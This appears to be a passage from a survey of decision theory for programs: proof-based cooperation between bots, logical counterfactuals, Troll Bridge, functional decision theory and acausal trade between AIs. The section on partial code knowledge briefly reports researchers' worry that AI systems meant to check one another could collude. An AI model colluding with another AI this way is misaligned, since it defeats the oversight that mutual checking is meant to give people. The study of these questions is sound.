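They also had to choose carefully how a proof refers to a program. If a proof refers to DupocBot by a code number, exchanging the two action symbols leaves the number unchanged, so the sentence is still about DupocBot. They therefore built the action symbols into the programs' names, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

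Now suppose that DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b when they meet. Exchanging C and D everywhere turns each program into the other and each action into its opposite. The result is the same match with the players' places exchanged, and in it CupodBot plays the opposite of a. Since CupodBot plays b, b is the opposite of a, and exactly one of the two programs cooperates. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the only one to cooperate. It therefore defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

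FairBot has the same result against its mirror image when proof length is unlimited. The new finding is that the result also holds at every limit k, however small, because the argument uses neither Löb's theorem nor an estimate of proof length. The argument applies only to proof systems that treat the two actions symmetrically.

Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library it uses needs to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

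About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can check its own proofs with limited resources. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the resources needed grow in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the bounded theorem.

### Proving that a search fails

Some matches remain undecided because one program has to prove that another program's search will fail. Proving that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing can itself take more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues described a program, AntiBot, that shows this. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate and so would prove something false. Therefore no such proof exists and AntiBot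 defects, but proving that it defects takes more than k symbols.

The same difficulty arises when DupocBot meets DBot, a program that simulates its opponent's move against DefectBot and plays the opposite. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove, within its length limit, that its own proof search fails against DefectBot. Both cooperate if this proof fits within the limit; otherwise DupocBot defects and exploits DBot.

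Whether such proofs fit depends on what Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. It concerns the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. For any particular n, the system can prove this by checking every candidate, but the resulting proof is very long. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot could find the proof it needs against DBot, about n symbols would be enough.

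PrudentBot without a limit on proof length has the same problem, which its designers solved by letting it use PA+1 for one of its checks. A program with a limit can only raise the limit. The PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues constructed uses the same limit for both checks. It cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the consistency proofs are short enough. Otherwise it defects against both, which defeats much of its purpose.

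Of the 78 pairings among the twelve main programs in the study, 69 have a definite outcome for large k, and the outcomes of the other nine depend on this problem. Duclaux and colleagues assumed for their main results that the proofs don't fit, then repeated the analysis assuming that they do.

### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs play a prisoner's dilemma to find out which would do well. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Three of the programs came from Mennen's 2013 LessWrong tournament.

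| Program | When it cooperates | DupocBot's payoff against it | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Never | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | If its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | If its opponent would defect against DefectBot | 3* | −1* |
| OBot | If its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | If its opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | 3* | −1* |
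| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects | 3 | −1 |

\* Both programs get 2 if the consistency proofs fit.

They then calculated all the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random. There are 21 "extreme" equilibria, and all the others are mixtures of these. In 16 of the 21, both players always cooperate and get 2. In four, both always defect and get 0. In the remaining one, each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

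DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. It removes the incentive to defect. For example, if a player chooses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third, an opponent who submits DefectBot gets 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2, the same as cooperating. If the player chose CooperateBot any more often, DefectBot would average more than 2.

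To see whether populations would reach an equilibrium, Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. They started 1,000 populations from random mixtures of the eight programs, and every one reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them, while only DupocBot survived in eight.

The result is less clear-cut with other programs or assumptions. One added program, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with everyone except opponents it can prove to be DupocBot. With this program and a similar one aimed at CupodBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. When the researchers assumed instead that the consistency proofs do fit, 95.9% of the original populations did. The other populations were still defecting when the simulations ended. DupocBot spreads very slowly when it is rare because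 it seldom meets another program that cooperates with it. Random starting mixtures usually contain a fair number of DupocBots, so we can learn little from these simulations about how cooperation could begin among defectors.

### Knowing only part of the opponent's code

Duclaux and colleagues then dropped the assumption that programs can read each other's code in full. Each program instead receives a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be. It works out what it would do against each, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, the program's "caution". A program with α = 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

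They measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In one version of the experiment, programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in the other if their code was similar. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution α | Similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
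|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. In the first version with α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges in the first version, where they cycle between programs. If the consistency proofs fit, each level of caution no longer has a single threshold, but high transparency still leads to full cooperation.

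Duclaux and colleagues also proved that some kinds of information don't help at all. If each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers, only the equilibria of the original game remain, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample cases, for example, deters defection only if the program can't tell the tests from the real game. They worry that AI systems meant to check one another could use what they know about each other to collude.

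These experiments suggest that cooperation does not require complete knowledge of the opponent, and their agents are somewhat closer to the realistic ones that LaVictoire and colleagues had in mind. But the uncertainty is limited, because the opponent is one of eight known programs and each program still reasons about each candidate with exact proofs. Demski's doubts in *Comparing Payor & Löb* concern agents that are unsure what follows from the code even when they have all of it.

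### What it would cost to run

The programs in these papers try every string in order until they find a proof. Critch and colleagues' version uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A shorter argument for cooperation, such as the one in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, greatly reduces the number of strings to try, but the search is still infeasible. Cutting a proof from 3,000 characters to 1,000, for example, would still leave about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. Duclaux and colleagues called such searches computationally impractical and, instead of running the programs, worked out what they would do.

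Critch and colleagues pointed out that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the designers must then know the proof in advance, and it has to work for both programs, which limits how much the programs can differ. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a cleverer search would let two DupocBots run on an ordinary computer, and left open how different the two could be. The Lean project gives some reason for optimism, since AI agents found many of its proofs about what the programs do. However, those proofs are in Lean, and DupocBot needs a proof in its own system that fits within its length limit.

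It is also unclear how high the limit must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might be if its assumption has a proof of k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, he suggests tabulating the smallest limits at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system.

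A penalty for searching for proofs could also change which programs survive, but the payoffs in the population study don't include one. In the final populations, DupocBot and CooperateBot both earn exactly 2, so even a small penalty would leave DupocBot worse off than CooperateBot. DupocBot would then become rarer until DefectBot could profit again.

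## Reasoning about actions one will not take: logical counterfactuals

FairBot and its relatives follow rules that their designers chose in advance, without comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting. An agent meant for problems that nobody foresaw has to make such comparisons itself, but it is unclear what the comparisons mean if the agent is a program. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program's code already fixes the one action it will take. To choose well, the program must work out what would happen if it took another action, but the statement that its code outputs something else is mathematically false, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is.

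A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Philosophers call conditionals whose "if" part is impossible "counterpossibles", and some of them seem sensible. For example, if every puzzle whose answer is quick to check were also quick to solve, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. This claim would still seem right even if someone proved that some of these puzzles cannot be solved quickly.

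Facing a copy raises the same problem. The agent and its copy run the same computation, so asking what the copy would do if the agent defected means asking what would follow if that computation output "defect". If a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, its forecast depends on that computation too. Causal decision theory avoids the impossible supposition by treating the agent's action as independent of its causes and changing only what the action physically affects. It therefore holds the copy's action fixed, even though the copy and the agent can't act differently. Soares and Fallenstein added that the predictor need not be perfect. An AI could face a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers, who know its code well enough to predict it 90% of the time.

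### Searching for proofs about one's own action

Proof-based UDT replaces the question "what would happen if I did a?" with a search for proofs:

```
Proof-based UDT:
    for each possible action a:
        find a payoff u for which PA proves "if I take a, I get u"
    take the action with the highest payoff found
```

The agent has the source code of its whole environment, including its own. Against a copy, PA can prove "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1", because both players run the same program, so the agent cooperates. It doesn't need to be told which parts of its environment are copies of itself, since the proofs establish this.

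*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) describes Slepnev and Nesov's model, in which the agent can use a halting oracle to learn whether PA proves a given statement. An earlier version searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the problem determined what that length should be.

Whether or not the search has a limit, the ordinary logical "if" causes problems because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Slepnev gave the example of an agent in a deterministic universe that takes one action. It is then also true that if the agent had taken a different action, Santa would have appeared. An agent that could prove which action it will take could therefore prove that the other actions would lead to any outcome.

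### The five-and-ten problem

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) showed how this can go wrong in a trivial choice. An agent can take 5 or 10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. For each action, it tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves is implied by the action. Suppose that the first payoff it tries is 5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10, and that PA can prove facts about this order. Let p be the statement that the agent takes 5.

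| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □p → □(the agent does not take 10) | The agent takes only one of the two |
| 2 | □p → □(if the agent takes 10, it gets 0) | An "if" statement with a false first part is true |
| 3 | □p → the agent records 0 for taking 10 | It tries 0 before any other payoff |
| 4 | □p → p | It records 5 for taking 5, and 5 is more than 0 |
| 5 | p | From line 4, by Löb's theorem |

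So the agent takes 5. Its belief that taking 10 would yield 0 is true in the logical sense, but only because it doesn't take 10. Researchers call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. Two FairBots cooperate through the same kind of self-fulfilling proof, but with a good outcome.

In April 2011, Nesov worked out a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. Line 1 of the table now leads to the opposite conclusion. If p were provable, PA would prove that the agent does not take 10, and the agent would therefore take 10. Line 4 then fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

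The rule never applies if PA proves only true statements, because applying it would make one of PA's theorems false. The rule also ensures that the agent finds the right payoffs. If PA proved both a wrong payoff and the right one for some action, PA would also prove that the agent does not take that action, and the rule would make the agent take it. Slepnev used this argument to show that his agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

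Playing chicken can seem like sabotage, since the agent protects itself by making its own behaviour unprovable. Benson-Tilsen was also unsure whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. But he proved that agents of this kind cannot avoid something equivalent. To guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs, the agent must start its search with the highest possible payoff for every action. An action that the agent provably won't take would then look like the best, so the agent would take it or another that looked equally good. Either choice would contradict PA's theorems, so PA cannot have ruled any action out.

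Soares and Fallenstein's version of the algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one. It works when an agent reasons about itself, but can fail when the agent assesses another program. In their example, a program always picks Low, and the options High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never picks Medium, and therefore that if it picks Medium, it gets 3. If the algorithm tests Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best option. Proof search gives good answers about the agent's own choices because the agent can't foresee them, which casts doubt on whether proof search captures what "would happen" means.

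The method is also limited as a theory of games. Commenters on Slepnev's post considered a game trivial if the agents and their payoffs were identical, and moderately difficult if the agents used different algorithms. They thought they had "no foothold at all" on games with different payoffs.

### Modal UDT and what counts as a fair test

Slepnev later restated the model as modal UDT, using provability logic, the logic behind modal agents. A decision problem becomes a list of formulas, one for each outcome, which may refer directly to the agent's action. The agent is also a list of formulas, one for each action, but these may refer to outcomes only inside a □. The fixed-point theorem then guarantees that every agent has exactly one result on every problem, just as every match between modal agents does. Modal UDT tries the best outcomes first, so it doesn't need the chicken rule, and a computer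 can work out its action without an oracle.

To ask whether modal UDT is optimal, we need to exclude problems that penalise it simply for its code. We can do this by considering only fair problems, in which any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. But for every modal decision theory T, there is a fair problem on which T does worse than some other agent. The problem computes which action T would take in that problem, then gives the second-best outcome to every agent that takes that action and the best outcome to every agent that takes a different one. An agent that always takes one of the other actions therefore does better than T.

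For every provably fair problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get, provided that modal UDT searches for proofs in PA with suitable true axioms added. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the added axioms can simply state which outcome each action leads to. However, an axiom asserting the consistency of a strong enough system, like those that define PA+1 and PA+2, is also sufficient. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that, on a provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove what that theory would do and what outcome it would get.

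The guarantee fails for some simple problems in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's action made in a formal system, even though prediction was the reason for studying UDT. A further gap, identified in *Third-person counterfactuals*, is that modal UDT chooses by working out what would follow if its own computation had a different output, whereas the theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better. So the theorem supports the agent's choices but does not explain what the agent's counterfactuals mean.

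### Functional decision theory

MIRI presented the idea to philosophers under another name. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argued that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. They compared an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will too. They called this relation between physical systems that compute the same function subjunctive dependence. It weakens but does not disappear if one of the systems sometimes makes mistakes.

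Here is how the three theories assess the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy:

| Theory | What it assumes about the copy | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | It cooperates with some probability p, whatever the agent does | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect |
| Evidential | The agent's action is evidence that the copy acts alike | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Functional | One function produces both actions | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

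Cooperation can also be best against an imperfect copy. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperation is better if the opponent matches the agent's choice more than 75% of the time.

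Evidential and functional theory differ in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives fatal cancer to 99% of those who have it, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth 1,000 and survival 1,000,000. If we assume that exactly the people with the lesion smoke, evidential theory values smoking at 11,000 and abstaining at 990,000, the same values it gives to taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem. It therefore recommends abstaining, although this can't remove the lesion. Functional theory recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision and smoking adds 1,000 whatever the chance of survival.

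Yudkowsky and Soares supported the distinction with a thought experiment about binding commitments. Before the prediction, even a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill it. The same person would refuse to commit to giving up smoking. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to the decision, even though in both the final act is correlated with an outcome it doesn't cause.

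*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in a philosophy journal. In the story behind the title, Death has already written down where each person will die. Someone in Damascus can stay or flee overnight to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, each option looks better the more likely the person is to choose the other. Functional decision theory recommends staying, because Death's book will probably name the city they choose either way, and fleeing would lose them a night's sleep.

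None of this explains how to work out what would follow if the function had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein had considered drawing a graph in which the agent's algorithm is a node that influences both players' actions. But they had no general method for recognising the same algorithm written in another programming language, or for deciding how a change in one algorithm's output should affect others that are only similar to it.

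### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his criticisms as Schwarz (2018), *On Functional Decision Theory*. His simplest complaint concerns Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He argued that a person who can see the million should take both boxes because leaving the $1,000 behind gains nothing. People in that situation get more if they follow causal decision theory. Functional decision theory does better only if we also count its effect on which situations people face.

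Yudkowsky and Soares count this effect deliberately. They answered the older charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality by pointing out that the predictor responds only to the predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Schwarz granted that an engineer designing an agent might count the effect too, but noted that an environment could equally well punish agents for using functional decision theory.

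He gave another example in which the theory seems to go wrong even by its own standard. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing, however, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If followers of the theory chose not to have children, he would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. He ends up worse off than a childless follower of causal theory. The supposition changes the decisions of everyone who has ever used the theory, as well as the agent's own.

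Schwarz suggested making agents cooperate with their copies by changing what they care about. If each player values both payoffs equally, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2, so cooperation is better whatever the other does. But an agent that cared about every opponent would also cooperate with DefectBot, and its own payoff would be 0. If it cared only about its copies, it would first have to recognise them, and would face the same problem as CliqueBot, which doesn't recognise a copy whose source code has an extra space.

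His most damaging objection is about the mathematics. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions whenever they prove something by contradiction, and they accept every consequence, including absurd ones. If functional theory worked like this, supposing that it recommends two boxes would imply both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million. If the agent remains certain of elementary arithmetic under the supposition, its probabilities are incoherent, because the axioms refute what it is supposing. It is also unclear whether supposing a different recommendation for this problem should change the theory's recommendations for others.

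Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks this difficulty affects fewer agents than it seems to, although he prefers causal decision theory. People don't know what function describes their decisions. They can suppose that their decision procedure, whatever it is, recommends taking one box, and this is an ordinary possibility because they might have had a different procedure. The supposition is impossible only for an agent that is certain which function it computes. The difficulty therefore doesn't arise for most people, but it does for an AI that can read its own source code, which is the case MIRI had in mind.

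For such agents, Kocurek pointed to several existing accounts of impossible suppositions. One adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, and another extends causal models to include mathematical facts. He favoured treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The agent's "not" may then break the usual logical rules, but the theorist can still assign coherent probabilities because the theorist's own "not" follows them. He acknowledged that the alternative meanings are very numerous and that this approach doesn't fully explain which ones an agent should consider.

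Philosophers are still developing such accounts. Standard theories of conditionals imply that if Hobbes had squared the circle, which is impossible, everything would have happened, including the cure of sick children in Afghanistan. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) avoids this with three layers of worlds. The middle layer contains impossible worlds that still obey classical logic, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, so we can reason about them normally. The outermost layer contains worlds where logic itself fails, including any world where PA's axioms hold but a program outputs something other than what PA proves it outputs. In this layer, the truth of each sentence has to be stipulated separately, so the logic can represent an agent's logical counterfactuals but can't supply them.

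### Troll Bridge

Demski described a problem for the chicken rule, based on results by MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, a bad reason means that PA is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing has a higher payoff than staying. Let q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that PA proves q.

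If the agent crosses anyway, PA must also have proved that crossing has a higher payoff. PA can prove from the agent's code that it crosses, so PA has proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes, and is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves □q → q. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves q, and the agent does not cross.

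Refusing to cross is understandable, because the agent can't prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded is odd, because crossing can't make PA inconsistent.

In a second version, the agent assigns probabilities and maximises expected utility. A chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar argument shows that the agent becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing increased it by 10, however unlikely it initially thought an explosion was. Agents that learn from experience can fail too. One based on logical inductors might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

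A reader replied that the reasoning seemed sane, because to cross, the agent would have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do, so it should not cross. Demski answered by analogy that a chess player considering a strange move should work out where it leads, without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a good move just because they never make it.

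The chicken rule thus blocks one kind of harmful proof but makes another possible. Demski did not recommend abandoning the rule, because spurious counterfactuals would then return, and they are much more common than trolls. He conceded that the problem might be too hard.

### Conditional probabilities after all?

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) defends a view close to evidential decision theory. Demski argues that an agent's expectation of what would happen if it took an action should match its expectation given that it takes the action, because otherwise someone can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts although together they guarantee a loss.

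This conflicts with Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), which gave a reason to keep them apart. Suppose an agent is almost sure to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it expects to be damaged and in need of an expensive repair, so the best action looks bad even though it wouldn't cause the damage.

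Troll Bridge is also a problem for Demski's view, because it defeats agents that use conditional probabilities. He proposed that the two expectations should agree in reality without one being calculated from the other. They could then differ inside a hypothesis. If PA proved that crossing was disastrous, the agent might still expect a good result from crossing, and cross. "Crossing is provably bad" would then no longer imply "the agent doesn't cross", so the proof fails and both expectations can be favourable. Demski had not constructed a theory with this property, though he thought the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" apart from some mathematics.

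The mathematics remains unfinished. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched results on when agents that use versions of UDT preserve their properties over time. They worked with expected utility instead of proofs, partly to avoid the obstacles that Löb's theorem creates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to several learning agents. It drops ordinary game theory's assumption that the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player changes strategy. Instead, it explicitly encodes how the players' policies may depend on the same function, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But this equilibrium requires a method of evaluating counterfactuals that everyone already accepts, and finding such a method is the problem the research began with.

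Others still defend approaches that need no logical counterfactuals. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes that agents choose the action with the highest utility according to their own subjective model of what each action would lead to. It judges a decision theory by what would happen if an intervention, such as education, made a whole population follow it, and finds its own proposal optimal under certain assumptions.

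Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argued that causal theory is right in every realistic version of Newcomb's problem. With the usual prizes, evidential theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a predictor could be that accurate using ordinary statistics about people. Neal thought it plainly sensible in such a case to take both boxes, and to defect in a similar prisoner's dilemma. He argued that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, so participants could not tell whether they were the simulation. Because the simulation's choice does cause the box to be filled, causal theory would then recommend taking one box too.

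Neal's standard participants are human, which matters for the second half of his argument. FairBot predicts its opponents by proof and never runs them, so a program facing FairBot could not turn out to be a simulation that FairBot is running.

Part of the disagreement may be about what a decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Christiano's view that the two camps differ over which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. Even if they settled that difference, a machine's designers would still have no general way to calculate what would follow if its code had a different output.

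## Acausal trade: bargains without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. They might live in different universes, or so far apart that light can never pass between them. Neither can punish the other for cheating. Each spends some of its own resources on what the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same.

The idea follows naturally from UDT, in which an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of a computation everywhere that computation occurs. One of those places could be the mind of a distant stranger who is trying to predict the agent. Unlike the work on FairBot, acausal trade has no central theorem. Most of the people who developed it worked outside MIRI, and they did so mostly in forum posts and informal papers.

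### Where the idea came from

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher used the argument that Hofstadter called superrationality as a basis for ethics. Someone who helps others has reason to expect that people who reason the same way will help too, even though one act does not cause the other. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld called Drescher's discussion the most extensive he knew of. Drescher also wrote about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, but he applied his argument only to people on Earth.

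*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a payment that benefits only a version of the player in another branch. Omega, an imaginary and perfectly honest predictor, tosses a coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks the player for $100, explaining that on heads it would have paid the player $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the player would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying just costs $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that use causal or evidential decision theory then refuse to pay, while agents that use UDT pay.

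Wei Dai proposed UDT five months later, partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish timeless decision theory. The agent in Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, has a list of programs it cares about, which can represent different universes. Some of them run the agent's own code as a subroutine. For each output it could give, the agent works out how all the programs would run, and it picks the output with the best overall result. Dai suggested that by default the list should cover every mathematical structure, since the physicist Max Tegmark might be right that they all exist physically.

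Drescher's argument requires agents who are at least similar. Fox's LessWrong wiki entry *Acausal trade* (2012) described trade between agents who may differ in both design and goals, and who may not even know that the other exists. *Gems from the Wiki* lists Nesov and Oesterheld among the entry's later editors.

None of these authors worked at MIRI when they wrote about acausal trade. Stuart Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2017, when he wrote a series of posts on the subject because he had never really understood it. Oesterheld wrote his paper for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that aims to prevent suffering. Critch had worked at MIRI but left before he wrote about acausal trade in 2023.

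### Two AIs in separate universes

Suppose that AI A wants as many statues as possible and AI B wants as many forests as possible, wherever they are. A's universe is better suited to forests and B's to statues. By making one statue fewer, A can grow three forests. By growing one forest fewer, B can make three statues. A trade would go as follows:

1. A infers that an AI like B probably exists. It can't observe B, but it might reason that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so other universes probably contain superintelligent AIs too.
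2. A works out what B values and what B could make for it.
3. A works out how B decides. In particular, it concludes that B will make statues if B predicts that A will grow forests, and otherwise won't.
4. A grows the forests. Meanwhile B has reasoned in the same way about A, and makes the statues.

Each AI gives up 1 and receives 3, so each gains 2. If only one gives, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither gives, nothing changes. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Duclaux and colleagues' population study. A's policy towards B is similar to FairBot's.

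A can't be sure that B exists and will reciprocate. If the probability is p, A's expected gain is 3p − 1.

| Probability that B exists and reciprocates | A's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 33⅓% | 0 |
| 20% | −0.4 |
| 10% | −0.7 |

The break-even probability is one third. A can fall below this even when it is fairly confident, because it has to be right about several things at once. Suppose it is 75% sure that B exists, 75% sure of B's values if it does, 75% sure that B trades at all, and 75% sure that B will predict A correctly. The product is about 32%, so A should not trade. At 80% each, the product is 41% and A gains a little. With a better rate of exchange, A could trade despite more doubt. If giving up one statue allowed a hundred more forests, and B could do as well for A, the break-even probability would be 1%.

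LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* argues that A would gain nothing by planning to grow forests and then backing out at the last moment, because a good enough predictor would foresee this as well, and B would make no statues.

The example also assumes that A cares about statues it will never see. Such concern is common, since people care about strangers in distant countries and wish that the dead had suffered less. An example on LessWrong is someone upset by news that an ancient artefact has been destroyed, even though, according to other reports, it never existed. But an AI that wanted statues only in its own universe would gain nothing from B.

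### Cooperation through similarity

Agents can also cooperate without contact because they reason alike. Oesterheld illustrated this with a game for 20 people who can't communicate. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. Defecting pays $5 more, whatever the others do. But if the players reason alike, one player's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will too. Cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

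Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* applies similar reasoning to elections. One vote almost never changes the result, but a voter can ask whether it would be worthwhile for everyone who reasons like them to vote.

A and B can trade even if their designs are quite different, as long as each can predict the other. Each makes its help conditional on the other's. In Oesterheld's game, the players don't predict each other in any detail or make their cooperation conditional on the others'. He regarded superrationality as a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents already know enough to infer that their decisions are correlated. Most discussions of acausal trade concern superintelligent AIs, but he recommended superrationality to people because it is much easier to apply.

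Cooperation through similarity also doesn't require the two sides to help each other. An agent might help someone who can do nothing for it, because this makes it more likely that similar agents elsewhere will help those who can do nothing for them, including the first agent.

Learning what the other players will do can destroy this kind of cooperation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post a card marked "cooperate" when a postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so it no longer gives a reason to cooperate. All the players hear something similar, and most defect. An updateless player avoids this by following the policy that looked best before the postal worker spoke.

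Oesterheld thought that people on Earth usually know too much about each other for superrationality to matter much, so he applied it to the universe as a whole, which may well be infinite and contain countless civilisations. Suppose someone who cares only about suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. They could reduce it slightly further, gaining 1 by their own values, or build a flourishing society worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about art and happiness. Somewhere an art lover may face the opposite choice, in a world full of art and neglected suffering. If the two reason alike, both do better by helping with what the other cares about.

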